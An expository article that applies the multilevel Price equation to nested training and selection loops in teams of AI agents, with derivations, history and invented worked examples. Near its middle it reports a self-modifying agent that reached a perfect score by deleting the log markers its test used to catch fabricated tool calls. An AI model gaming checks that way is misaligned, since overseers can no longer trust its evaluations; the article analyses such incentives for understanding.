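# Nested optimization loops in AI agent systems, analyzed with the multilevel Price equation

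## Optimization loops in agent systems and the Price equation

The Price equation is an exact formula for the change in a trait's average value between a population and its descendant population. It comes from evolutionary biology, where George Price published it in the early 1970s, but it does not refer to genes or living things. Its multilevel form applies to populations divided into groups, and it separates selection among the members of each group from selection among the groups.

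AI agent systems have that kind of structure. An agent system is a team of AI agents that work on a task together and that a developer can train, select or deploy as a whole. The agents are usually language models that can take actions such as running code or searching files, and often they are copies of one model. Some optimization processes act on the individual agents and others act on the team, and the two kinds can favor different behavior.

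### Four loops around one system

In an example system that repairs faults in a large software project, a lead agent divides the job among specialists. One traces the fault, one writes patches, one writes tests, and one looks for similar faults elsewhere in the code. All the agents read and post to a shared message board, so a finding posted by one specialist, whether true or false, becomes the starting point for the others. A natural trait to track in this team is how often an agent shares verified results, meaning results it checked before posting.

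The four processes that shape this system differ in what they change and how fast they run. The speeds are only order-of-magnitude estimates and depend heavily on how long a job takes.

The fastest loop is search at inference time, while the trained system is working. In best-of-n sampling with n equal to eight, the patch writer may draft eight patches, a scorer ranks them, and only the top one reaches the board. The lead agent can do the same with plans. Search changes which text survives but not the models' weights, which are the numbers that training sets. One round takes seconds or minutes, and a long job can contain hundreds of rounds. The effect ends with the job unless the system stores the winners in a memory or a prompt for later use.

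Rewards to single agents take effect during training. For example, the tracer might earn a point for every fault it reports. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the tracer's weights so that whatever behavior earned points becomes more frequent. Each adjustment takes minutes or hours, and a training run makes hundreds or thousands of them over days or weeks.

Training on the system's result uses the same method with a different score. The developer grades only the finished repair and gives every agent that grade as a shared reward. This also changes the weights, but each grade requires a complete run of the whole team, so information arrives more slowly. The grade also doesn't show which specialist deserved it.

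Choice among finished systems is slower still, with each round taking weeks or months. Developers save snapshots of a system during training (checkpoints), test them and keep a few. Later, customers adopt one product and drop another. This stage changes how many copies of each system run, but not how any agent behaves.

An inner loop is a fast process that runs inside a slower one, the outer loop, which keeps, discards or adjusts the inner loop's results. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes a number of learning algorithms as a fast loop that refines performance and a slow loop that picks which refinement seeds the next round. Loops in agent systems nest less neatly. For example, a developer can add an individual reward and a shared reward into one score, so that two of the loops run at the same speed, in the same update.

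If checking takes time and the tracer earns points per report, an agent that posts unchecked guesses may earn more points than a careful one, even though teams with careful agents repair more software. Individual rewards then push the average frequency of verification down, while selection among systems pushes it up. The average alone doesn't reveal these pressures, because it would stay flat both if there were no pressure and if two strong pressures cancelled.

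### From a change in an average to the Price equation

Separating the pressures requires only the definition of an average, not a theory of how agents behave. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) gives perhaps the most compact derivation.

Agent $i$ in the first round makes up a fraction $q_i$ of the population and has trait value $z_i$. Its fitness $w_i$ is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, or the weight it receives there. Mean fitness is $\bar w = \sum q_i w_i$ and the mean trait is $\bar z = \sum q_i z_i$.

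The next round needs some care, because the labels still refer to the ancestors. The symbol $q_i'$ stands for the fraction of the new population that descends from agent $i$, whatever those descendants now look like, so $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar w$. Likewise $z_i'$ is the average trait among the descendants of $i$, and $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$ is how far they differ from their ancestor. The change in the mean trait is then

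$$\Delta \bar z = \sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i .$$

Put in the expressions for $q_i'$ and $z_i'$ and multiply both sides by $\bar w$:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \sum q_i w_i\,(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \bar w\,\bar z .$$

Since $\bar z$ is itself a sum over the agents, the parts that contain the old trait values combine, and the parts that contain the changes stand alone:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \sum (w_i - \bar w)\, q_i z_i + \sum q_i w_i\,\Delta z_i .$$

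Two sums are left on the right. In the first, the deviations $w_i - \bar w$ average to zero, so one can subtract $\bar z$ from every $z_i$ without altering the total, and what remains is $\sum q_i (w_i - \bar w)(z_i - \bar z)$. That is the covariance of fitness and trait. The second sum is the average of $w_i \Delta z_i$, for which statisticians write $E$, for expectation. Hence the Price equation:

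$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. Here it is the average, over all agents, of the product of two differences: the agent's fitness minus the mean fitness, and its trait minus the mean trait. The covariance is positive and the mean trait rises if agents that verify more than average also tend to leave more copies than average. The mean trait falls if they tend to leave fewer. If all agents verify equally often, the covariance is zero, even if the rewards would have strongly favored some verification rates over others.

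The covariance can also be written as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line of fitness against the trait. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that this puts Darwin's argument in symbols, since selection needs variation and that variation must be correlated with fitness. Slope times variance gives the selection part of the change exactly, even if the points lie on a curve or are scattered in a cloud.

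The transmission term, $E(w\,\Delta z)$, includes every change between an agent and its copies, whether it comes from mutation, learning or a developer's edit to a prompt. Each change is weighted by fitness, so an agent that leaves no copies contributes nothing. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes a variant in which the transmission term weights all agents equally and the covariance uses the descendants' trait values. Both versions give the same total change but divide it differently between selection and transmission, so a reported "selection" figure is ambiguous unless the version is stated.

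The Price equation doesn't require the members of a population to reproduce. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), which introduced the covariance form, uses a class of students as one illustration. Suppose that the chance of passing a course varies with IQ and that nobody's IQ changes during the course. The covariance term then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it. If IQs do change, the calculation also needs the transmission term. A training run that drops some agents and alters the rest likewise needs both terms.

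### Adding the second level

Let the agents now belong to systems. Write $s$ for a system and $j$ for an agent inside it, so that the agent has fitness $w_{sj}$ and trait $z_{sj}$, and let $W_s$ and $Z_s$ be the averages of these within system $s$. The one-level equation holds for any units, so it holds with whole systems as the units:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}_s(W_s, Z_s) + E_s(W_s\,\Delta Z_s).$$

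Look at the quantity inside the last bracket. It is mean fitness times the change in the mean trait, for the agents of one system. But that is the left side of the Price equation over again, for a smaller population, and the equation applies to it:

$$W_s\,\Delta Z_s = \mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{sj}, z_{sj}) + E_j(w_{sj}\,\Delta z_{sj}).$$

Substituting this gives the two-level form:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_s(W_s, Z_s)}_{\text{between systems}} + \underbrace{E_s\big[\mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{sj}, z_{sj})\big]}_{\text{within systems}} + \underbrace{E_s\big[E_j(w_{sj}\,\Delta z_{sj})\big]}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

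Mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals the between-system term, plus the average within-system term, plus transmission. In the repair example, the between-system term is positive if teams whose agents verify more have more copies per agent. The within-system term is negative if, in a typical team, agents that verify more than their teammates are copied less. Transmission covers changes in how often individual agents verify from one round to the next. If teams differ in size, the averages over systems must give larger teams more weight. The same substitution can extend the expansion down to rival answers within one agent.

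Lehtonen points out in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* that selection inside a group looks like faulty copying to an observer who sees only whole groups. For example, a developer copies a team because its agents verify often. Some rounds later, the copy's agents verify less. The developer may attribute this to noise in training, when competition inside the team has replaced the careful agents with quicker ones.

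Many published versions of the multilevel Price equation include only the two covariance terms and omit the third, which measures systematic differences between offspring and their parents. Lehtonen's version explicitly assumes there are no such differences. The version in *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance and the evolution of institutions, also omits the third term. The assumption is often harmless for genes. But agents learn, and the third term may well account for most of the change in a system under training, so this analysis must keep it.

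### Price, Hamilton and group selection

Price had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, as a science journalist and as an engineer at IBM before he took up evolutionary genetics at the age of 44 and moved to the Galton Laboratory in London in 1967. W. D. Hamilton's work on altruism, behavior that harms the individual and benefits others, drew him to the field. Hamilton had argued in 1964 that altruism can spread when it goes to relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. According to Lehtonen, Price found this conclusion grim because it left so little room for kindness beyond the family, and he set out to check it. The conclusion held up, and the same mathematics also covered spite.

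Alan Robertson in 1966 and C. C. Li in 1967 had already reached expressions similar to Price's covariance between a character and fitness. Price's 1970 note dealt mainly with gene frequencies. His second paper, in 1972, presented the mathematics as applying to selection in general and expanded the equation to cover groups. Hamilton had not expected the extension to groups. In his recollection, reprinted in Prosocial World (2022), Price asked him whether he had seen how the formula worked for group selection. Hamilton thought group selection was too woolly an idea for a working biologist and wondered whether Price actually believed in it.

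Hamilton had reasons for the scorn. In the first half of the century, biologists had commonly explained traits as good for the group or the species without asking how such a trait could survive against group members that took the benefits and contributed nothing. Most of the field had rejected group selection for that reason by the late 1960s. Hamilton nevertheless took up the equation and used it to separate the levels of selection in one half of a 1975 essay on human social behavior. The commentary in Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man* calls that half an elegant exposition.

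According to Gardner, the Price equation largely resolved the dispute between kin selection and group selection. Both accounts start from one covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population. The kin selection account divides it into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits, while the group selection account divides it into a part between groups and a part within them. Because they divide the same total, both give the same direction of change in the trait. The algebra also gives neither side grounds to presume that the group term or the individual term is larger. Not everyone considers the matter closed. Wilson and Wilson treat the rejection of group selection as a mistake that later research has corrected, and they want multilevel selection to be the foundation of sociobiology, which is a stronger position than saying that the two accounts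 are equivalent.

The Price equation was slow to gain recognition, and it came into use as a modeling tool only in the early 1980s, when Jon Seger used it to model relatedness. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) cites a letter of August 1973 in which Price told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The covariance between trait and reward is the slope of reward on the trait times the variance of the trait, so a small covariance may mean that the rewards hardly depend on the trait or that the agents hardly differ in it. The difference matters to someone who wants to repair a reward scheme.

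### An identity and not a model

The derivation only rearranged a definition and assumed nothing about agents, rewards or competition. The Price equation is therefore an identity, true of any two populations once someone has specified who descends from whom, and no data could contradict it. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent, which is correct but unhelpful. Frank, who called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, denies that this makes it worthless, since much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in two ways. Gardner answers that a child learning football does need to hear that the aim is to score more goals. On that view, the equation serves to define selection rather than to predict its course.

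The critics are right about prediction. Given the fitnesses and trait changes for one round, the equation gives the new mean. Calculating the mean after the next round requires a new covariance, which can't be derived from the new mean alone. To get it, one has to observe the second round or assume something about how fitness depends on the trait.

Unlike the Price equation, a model of multilevel selection makes assumptions about how selection works. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) studies groups that contain cooperators, which help their group at a cost to themselves, and defectors, which do not. Within each group, individuals replace one another according to an assumed payoff. Whole groups also copy themselves and replace other groups, at a rate that is an assumed function of their share of cooperators. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength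 of competition between groups relative to competition within them. These assumptions make it possible to calculate how the mix of groups changes over time, but they can be wrong for a particular population, for instance because real groups do not compete at the assumed rate. The Price equation has no $\lambda$, and errors can enter only through the data or the choice of units.

The two kinds of mathematics combine well. *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (2024) concerns genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by copying and varying candidates. It assumes a process in which a randomly chosen level reproduces at each step. It derives a multilevel Price equation for that process and uses the equation to organize a proof that the levels do not conflict when one parameter is zero. The result depends on the assumed process.

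The equation can be used to analyze recorded data even without a model. Frank distinguishes a deductive use, which predicts an outcome from assumed fitnesses, from an inductive use, which infers the fitnesses from two observed populations and the links between them. Field biologists can rarely get all of those links, but developers of agent systems can log every copy, discarded checkpoint and score. Price did not recommend the covariance form for numerical work but thought it helped with reasoning, because at any step of a hypothesis one can picture fitness plotted against the trait and consider whether the plot would really have a slope. Developers can apply the same check to a proposed reward scheme before training anything.

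### The question for agent systems

We can look for evidence that the inner loops of an agent system shape its parts against the system by measuring the terms of the Price equation. The relevant pattern is a trait with a positive between-system term and a negative within-system term, which means that teams with more of the trait do better, but agents with more of it do worse within their team. The equation can establish this pattern for any round with adequate records, though there are limits on reading its terms as causes. Working out the conditions under which inner loops would have this effect requires a model, because it concerns systems that nobody has yet run.

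Direct applications to AI are few and recent, and none covers a team like the one that repairs software. *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* deals with evolving candidate solutions. *From Firms to Computation* applies the two-level form to organizations, with teams, departments and firms as the groups. Frank's 2025 paper extends the equation to learning algorithms, including ones that update a single set of parameters and have no population. Applying this work to teams of language-model agents is an inference, but a plausible one, since the algebra does not depend on what the units are.

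*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) is about people who use AI, but it suggests what an answer about conditions could look like. In its model, people use no AI, use it as a complement to their own work, or use it as a substitute. The complement strategy disadvantages the individual but benefits the group. It spread only when people learned almost entirely from their own group, above 0.9 on a scale from 0 (everyone can learn from everyone) to 1 (nobody learns from outsiders). A team of agents that reads a public message board or trains on other teams' transcripts might be well below such a threshold, though the threshold for agents would depend on how they copy one another.

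## Choosing the units, the trait and the copying relation

To apply the Price equation to an agent system, an analyst has to decide what the parts are, how they form groups, which trait to follow, and which later units count as copies of which earlier ones. The equation holds for any consistent set of choices, so its terms add up to the right total even when the choices are bad, but the terms may then not describe anything that happened in the system.

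### What an agent consists of

In the repair team, the tracer consists of weights, a prompt that describes its role, some memory entries from earlier jobs, and the text it has read on the current job. It may also have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a fixed model. While it runs, it produces messages and sampled answers. The analyst could count copies of any of these, and each can be copied or kept without the others. For example, a developer can move the tracer's prompt to another model, and a memory entry can outlast the agent that wrote it.

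Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. Roughly, genes are replicators and bodies are interactors. The running tracer is an interactor because it posts the reports and collects the points, while its weights, prompt and memory entries are replicators. How often it shares verified results is therefore a trait of the running agent, but the files are what get copied. If the tracer checks its reports because of an instruction in its prompt, we should count copies of the prompt.

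Agents also change while they run, so it matters whether a copy begins from its parent's starting state or its final state. Frank illustrates copying from the starting state with a simplified version of a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and a random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the single target string. Individuals then flip bits at random for a while. Those that hit the target leave more copies, but the copies carry the string their parent inherited. The trial and error still helps, because individuals whose strings start near the target hit it more often and so leave more copies.

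An agent may work out a good checking routine during a job and then lose its context. The routine may earn the agent more copies, but they have to work it out again unless the system saves it to memory. Passing on such improvements can make adaptation much faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) simulates a population after a change in its environment, when only one individual in 10,000 has the right behavior. Selection among fixed behaviors took 145 generations on average to remove 99% of the loss in growth. It took 22 when the other individuals also closed a tenth of their remaining gap each generation and passed the improvement on.

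### Copies, fitness and rounds

The table covers the repair team's four loops and two more. Its durations are rough estimates. Storing prompts and memory entries lets the results of search outlast a job. In population-based training, a developer trains many models in parallel and repeatedly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

| Loop | What the loop copies | Fitness | One round |
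|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | The text of an answer, onto the board or into a later prompt | 1 for the top-ranked answer, 0 for the rest | Seconds to minutes |
| Storing prompts and memory entries | A stored text, into the contexts of later agents | How many later agents load it | One job, often hours |
| Rewards to single agents | An agent's weights, in altered form | One successor, whatever the reward | Minutes to hours |
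| Shared reward | The team's weights, in altered form | One successor, whatever the grade | Hours, since each grade needs a full run |
| Population-based training | A strong model's weights and training settings, in place of a weak model's | How many places in the population the model fills afterward | Hours to days |
| Choice among checkpoints and products | The complete system | How many copies the developer keeps or customers run | Weeks to months |

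In the entries for the two reward loops, each set of weights has exactly one successor, because an update replaces one set with one new set regardless of the size of the reward. Fitness therefore does not vary, the covariance is zero, and the whole change falls into the transmission term. An analyst can get a different answer by treating the agent's possible behaviors as the units and weighting each by its probability in the average. That choice raises the separate question of whether a gradient step is a kind of selection.

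Fitness also differs from performance, because an accurate agent that nobody deploys leaves no copies. *From Firms to Computation* rightly separates the two for AI agents, treating accuracy and speed as performance, and usage, computing resources, user adoption and update frequency as fitness. But its list of fitness measures is too broad. Fitness has to convert an agent's share of the population in one round into its share in the next. Computing resources can do that if the average weights agents by the computing power they receive. Update frequency can't, because how often an agent is updated doesn't determine its share.

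The same paper adds terms that pair the fitness of human workers with the performance of the AI agents beside them, and vice versa. These terms may be interesting, but they aren't part of the Price equation, which multiplies each unit's fitness by that same unit's trait. To separate humans from AI agents, or tracers from patch writers, one can treat each kind as a subgroup and add a level to the equation.

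How easily an analyst can find the fitness values depends on who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Population-based training is a breeder scenario, and an analyst can read the copying rule in its code. Adoption by customers is closer to an ecosystem, so someone has to count the running copies.

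The analysis must also use the same time interval at every level. Frank allows for several updates inside each group per round of the outer loop, either by summing them or by comparing only the values at the start and the end. With an interval of a month, each memory entry would then have one fitness value covering hundreds of rounds of storage. The analysis would probably show no selection between systems if the interval were only an hour, because no developer would have copied or dropped one yet.

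### Lewontin's three conditions

The table lists what each loop copies, but it doesn't show whether the loop amounts to natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), the variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). A population evolves while all three hold. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

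Best-of-n sampling has variation and differences in fitness, but usually no inheritance. Lewontin reports a similar view of the origin of life, in which the earliest organic molecules formed without using existing molecules as templates, so there was no heredity and natural selection could not begin. Eight patches that a model drafts from one prompt are like those molecules. If two of the eight come with a test and the scorer picks one of those two, the share of patches with a test rises from 0.25 before selection to 1 after it. On the next job the model starts afresh, and on average two of its eight drafts again come with a test. If we still count the new drafts as offspring of the winner, the selection term is +0.75 and the transmission term is −0.75. If the winning patch goes into the next prompt as an example, it becomes a template, and inheritance is possible.

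Stored prompts and memory entries can meet all three conditions. They differ, agents load some more often than others, and a copied text is identical to its source until someone edits it. The differences in fitness need checking because they can depend on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments on RNA molecules that show this. With an inhibitor present, the ordinary type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes, but without it both doubled every minute. A memory entry that recommends careful checking may likewise spread only where something in the system rewards checking.

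When the weights are the units, individual and shared rewards only resemble selection. The weights may vary, for instance when each specialist has its own adapter, and training passes on the old weights in altered form, but the number of successors does not differ. In population-based training it does differ, and a copy also inherits whatever its parent has learned, so all three conditions for selection hold.

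Choosing among checkpoints meets the conditions if the developer resumes training from the chosen checkpoint or ships it. But two checkpoints from a single run are ancestor and descendant, so they don't belong to the same generation. Products meet the conditions more clearly because customers run exact copies and developers usually build each new version from the previous one.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions to AI agents at roughly this outermost level. It replaces inheritance with "retention", which includes adaptation from earlier versions and learning from other AIs. Legal systems and car designs also meet that standard. Retention may be enough for an argument about the outcome of competition, but the Price equation requires specifying which later agent descends from which earlier one, and an agent that learns from fifty others has no obvious parent.

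*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is routine in AI but heritable variation is not naturally present, because many models are single, monolithic entities. This fits the two reward loops but fits agent systems less well, because they contain many texts that can be copied and varied, and some systems vary their own code. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their code, test the variants and keep the successful ones. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test used to detect made-up tool calls. The system had both heritable variation and fitness, but the fitness was for a trait other than the one the developers wanted.

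### When all the agents run the same weights

Many agent systems use one model for every role. If the weights alone determine the trait, every agent in such a system $s$ has the same trait value, so the within-system covariance is zero even if the agents' fitnesses differ. For example, the lead agent could replace every test writer with a tracer without changing the average trait value.

Usually the weights are only part of the explanation. Let $g_s$ be the verification rate that the shared weights would produce with a neutral prompt, and let $c_{sj}$ be agent $j$'s departure from it because of its context, memory, role or tools. Then $z_{sj} = g_s + c_{sj}$, and since $g_s$ is constant within the system,

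$$\mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{sj}, z_{sj}) = \mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{sj}, c_{sj}).$$

For example, let $g_s$ be 0.6. The tracer is prompted to work fast, which lowers its rate to 0.3, the test writer's prompt raises its rate to 0.9, and the other two specialists stay at 0.6. If the lead agent now runs two tracers and no test writer, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.45, entirely through selection within the system. This drop lasts only if the new tracer gets the old one's prompt. Chance differences don't last, though they can covary with fitness in the records. Of two agents with the same weights and prompt, one may check seven of its ten reports and the other five, but their copies will return to the common rate.

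Individual rewards can do harm even when the within-system term is zero. If the tracer earns points for unchecked reports and the update goes into the shared weights, all four specialists may start to check less. The Price equation counts this change in $g_s$ as transmission.

A body grown from a single cell has a similar structure. Its cells begin with the same genes, so there is little variation for selection among them to act on. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod models how such bodies could have evolved. Cooperating cells help the body but divide more slowly than defectors, which divide 1.1 times as fast in one version. Mutation turns cooperators into defectors at a rate of 0.003, so variation builds up as the body grows. A gene that sets aside a germ line, whose cells divide for 5 units of time instead of 40, reduces the number of mutations that reach the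 next generation. Once that gene had spread, the frequency of cooperation rose from almost zero to more than 0.9.

Agents differ from the cells of a body in several ways. Copying a weights file introduces no mutations, so a thousand agents on one model are more uniform than a thousand cells. But agents have nothing like a germ line for their memories and prompts, so what one agent writes can pass to the next team or, through the message board, to all its teammates. A developer can also build a team from several companies' models, which makes it more like a clump of unrelated cells than a body.

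Lewontin gives a closer biological parallel from parts of a cell that replicate outside the nucleus. In the red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle in the cell fluid displaces the normal one, but a fungus with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among particles therefore favors the abnormal particle, while selection among fungi opposes it. Memory entries could behave the same way among agents with identical weights, if an entry with an instruction to skip checks spreads through a team and the developer then discards the team.

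### Counting members or counting groups

A group can succeed by having many offspring members or by founding many new groups. Damuth and Heisler named these two perspectives multilevel selection 1 and 2 (MLS1 and MLS2) in 1988. In MLS1, a system's fitness is the average number of copies that its agents leave, which is how the two-level equation defines $W_s$. In MLS2, it is the number of new systems that the old one founds, here $Y_s$, which takes the place of $W_s$ in the one-level equation for whole systems:

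$$\bar Y\,\Delta \bar Z = \mathrm{Cov}_s(Y_s, Z_s) + E_s(Y_s\,\Delta Z_s).$$

Counting agents and counting teams can even give opposite directions of change. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat 2023) describes one kind of group that founds two groups and triples its members, and another that founds three groups but only doubles its members. Applied to agents, a careful team of six with a verification rate of 0.8 might leave two teams of nine, while a quick team of six with a rate of 0.4 leaves three teams of four. The average rate then rises from 0.6 to 0.64 across agents but falls from 0.6 to 0.56 across teams. Both averages are correct because they describe different units.

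Philosophers disagree about whether MLS1 and MLS2 are different processes. Samir Okasha argues that the difference is factual. Bourrat replies that a group consists of its members, so the two kinds of fitness must be related even if nobody knows how. He adds that they can diverge in the long run only if groups can grow without limit and small groups are not disadvantaged by their size. The numbers above support him. If the pattern continued, the quick teams would shrink by a third each round and have less than one agent each after five rounds. The problem is often smaller still for software, because a product normally has a fixed roster, and the two counts agree when all teams are the same size.

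MLS1 suits training, where developers copy, replace and adjust individual agents and can log what happens to each. It also shows selection within systems separately, whereas the MLS2 equation includes it in $\Delta Z_s$. MLS2 suits the copying of a whole product, since a customer who installs the repair team takes all its agents at once and no specialist can gain more copies than another. An analyst who also wants to track changes inside the product between installations needs a second Price equation for the agents of each system.

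### Signs of a poor choice

Some platforms keep a pool of agents and assemble a new team for every job. MLS1 can still be used there, because it only requires knowing which team each agent belonged to while it earned its fitness, but MLS2 can't, because no team is the parent of another. An analyst can check for descent between teams in the records. Michod measures inheritance at the group level by how closely offspring groups resemble their parent group. If teams differ clearly in one round and those differences predict nothing about their supposed descendants, the line of descent is probably an artifact of the analyst's bookkeeping.

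The descent of the agents themselves can also be hard to trace. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) arranges programs on a tree in which each has one parent, and acknowledges that this rules out merged codebases and partial reuse. But developers do merge models. Suppose a developer replaces two models, one that verifies 90% of its results and one that verifies 30%, with a merged model that verifies 70%. The average rises by 0.1. If each parent gets half the credit for the merged model, selection contributes nothing and transmission contributes the full 0.1. If the first parent gets all the credit, selection contributes +0.3 and transmission −0.2. When the terms depend this much on how credit is assigned, only their total is meaningful. An agent built on a newly purchased model is a harder case, because it has no ancestor in the population and the equation in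 its usual form has no term for newcomers.

Some traits belong to a group but not to its individual members. Bourrat's example is the density of particles in a collective. For a team of agents, examples might be division of labor or diversity of approaches. An analyst could give every member its team's score, but the within-system term would then be zero by construction, because the members would not differ. That zero would look the same as the one that shared weights produce, but it would contain no information about the agents. The one-level equation with whole systems as units is a better choice for such a trait, unless the analyst can replace the trait with something individual agents do, such as how often each one tries a method that no teammate has tried.

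## Calculating selection within and between systems

Once an analyst has settled the units, the trait and the copying relation, calculating the terms takes only arithmetic. In this invented example, two teams of agents, system A and system B, contain ten configurations each. A configuration is one agent's prompt and memory, and all twenty agents run on the same model. Sharers post the results they have verified to their team's message board and have trait value $z = 1$. Hoarders keep such results to themselves and have $z = 0$. System A has eight sharers and system B has two.

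In the next round each configuration leaves

$$w = 1 + 2p - 0.5z$$

copies, where $p$ is the share of sharers in its own system. The $2p$ stands for what every member gains from verified results on the board, and the 0.5 for what a sharer loses in time spent posting. Copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. Nobody can run a tenth of an agent, so a fitness of 2.1 is an average over many repetitions.

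| | System A | System B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers and hoarders at the start | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Copies per sharer | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Copies per hoarder | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Sharers in the next round | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| All configurations in the next round | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Mean fitness | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Share of sharers before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of sharers after | 0.764 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

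Sharing becomes rarer in system A and rarer in system B, but more common in the two together.

The between-system term uses each system's distance from the overall averages. System A's mean fitness is 0.45 above the average of 1.75, and its share of sharers is 0.3 above the average of 0.5. System B is below both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two distances is 0.135 for each system, so the covariance is 0.135.

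The within-system term compares configurations with their own teammates. In system A, sharers are 0.1 below the team's mean fitness and 0.2 above its mean trait, while hoarders are 0.4 above the mean fitness and 0.8 below the mean trait. Weighting by their shares gives $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times (-0.32) = -0.08$. System B also gives −0.08, so that is the average. The two terms add up to

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = 0.135 - 0.08 = 0.055, \qquad \Delta\bar z = \frac{0.055}{1.75} = 0.031 .$$

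The direct count agrees, because 18.6 sharers among 35 copies is 0.531.

### Simpson's paradox

An association that holds in every part of a population can vanish or reverse in the whole, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. In the invented example, sharers leave half a copy fewer than hoarders in each system, but over both systems they average 1.86 copies against the hoarders' 1.64. This is because most sharers are in system A, where even a sharer leaves more copies than a hoarder does in system B. The reversal could not happen if both systems had the same share of sharers.

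Bacteria can produce the same pattern. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) built two strains of *E. coli*. Producers made a molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in all the cells around them, and nonproducers benefited without the burden of making it. Nonproducers grew faster in every mixture, but mixtures that began with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by 0.105 on average across 19 trials, although it had not risen in any single mixture.

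When Chuang and colleagues waited until the cultures stopped growing before counting, cultures with 20% and 80% producers had reached similar sizes and the paradox disappeared. A fixed roster has a similar effect in agent systems. If the developer cuts both invented systems back to ten configurations without changing their proportions, the overall share is the plain average of 0.764 and 0.138, which is 0.451. System A's faster growth then no longer affects the overall share, and sharing falls.

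In *Units of Selection* (2024), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober considers the paradox essential for understanding how selection can make altruism more common. *The Evolution of Altruism* (2022) disputes that Sober and David Sloan Wilson's group selection model is a case of the paradox, and interprets the model without a force of group selection or fitness values for groups. The invented example does fit the encyclopedia's definition, since the association between sharing and copying reverses. But the objection has some merit here too, because the direct count reached 0.531 without giving either system a fitness. The calculation alone therefore can't establish that selection acted on systems as wholes.

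### The same payoffs in different groups

With the same payoff rule, ten sharers and ten hoarders, changing who works with whom leaves mean fitness at 1.75.

| Sharers in the two systems | Between-system term | Within-system term | Share of sharers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.135 | −0.08 | 0.531 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.06 | −0.105 | 0.474 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.015 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
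| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.429 |

When all the sharers are in one system, the within-system term is zero because no sharer competes with a hoarder. When the systems have 6 and 4 sharers, they are so alike that the better one has little advantage, and sharing falls to 0.44. Sharing reduces an agent's copies by 0.5 in every case, so a developer who knew only the payoffs could not tell whether sharing would spread.

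The outcome depends on how much of the variation lies between systems. The variance of the trait over all twenty configurations is always 0.25. Call the part between systems $V_b$, so that the average variance within systems is $0.25 - V_b$. A system's mean fitness is $1 + 1.5p$, because the cost of sharing takes 0.5 off the 2, and therefore

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = 1.5\,V_b - 0.5\,(0.25 - V_b) = 2V_b - 0.125 .$$

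Sharing rises if $V_b$ is above 0.0625, a quarter of the total variance. $V_b$ is 0.09 for the 8 and 2 grouping, so sharing rises there, but only 0.04 for the 7 and 3 grouping, which is below the threshold.

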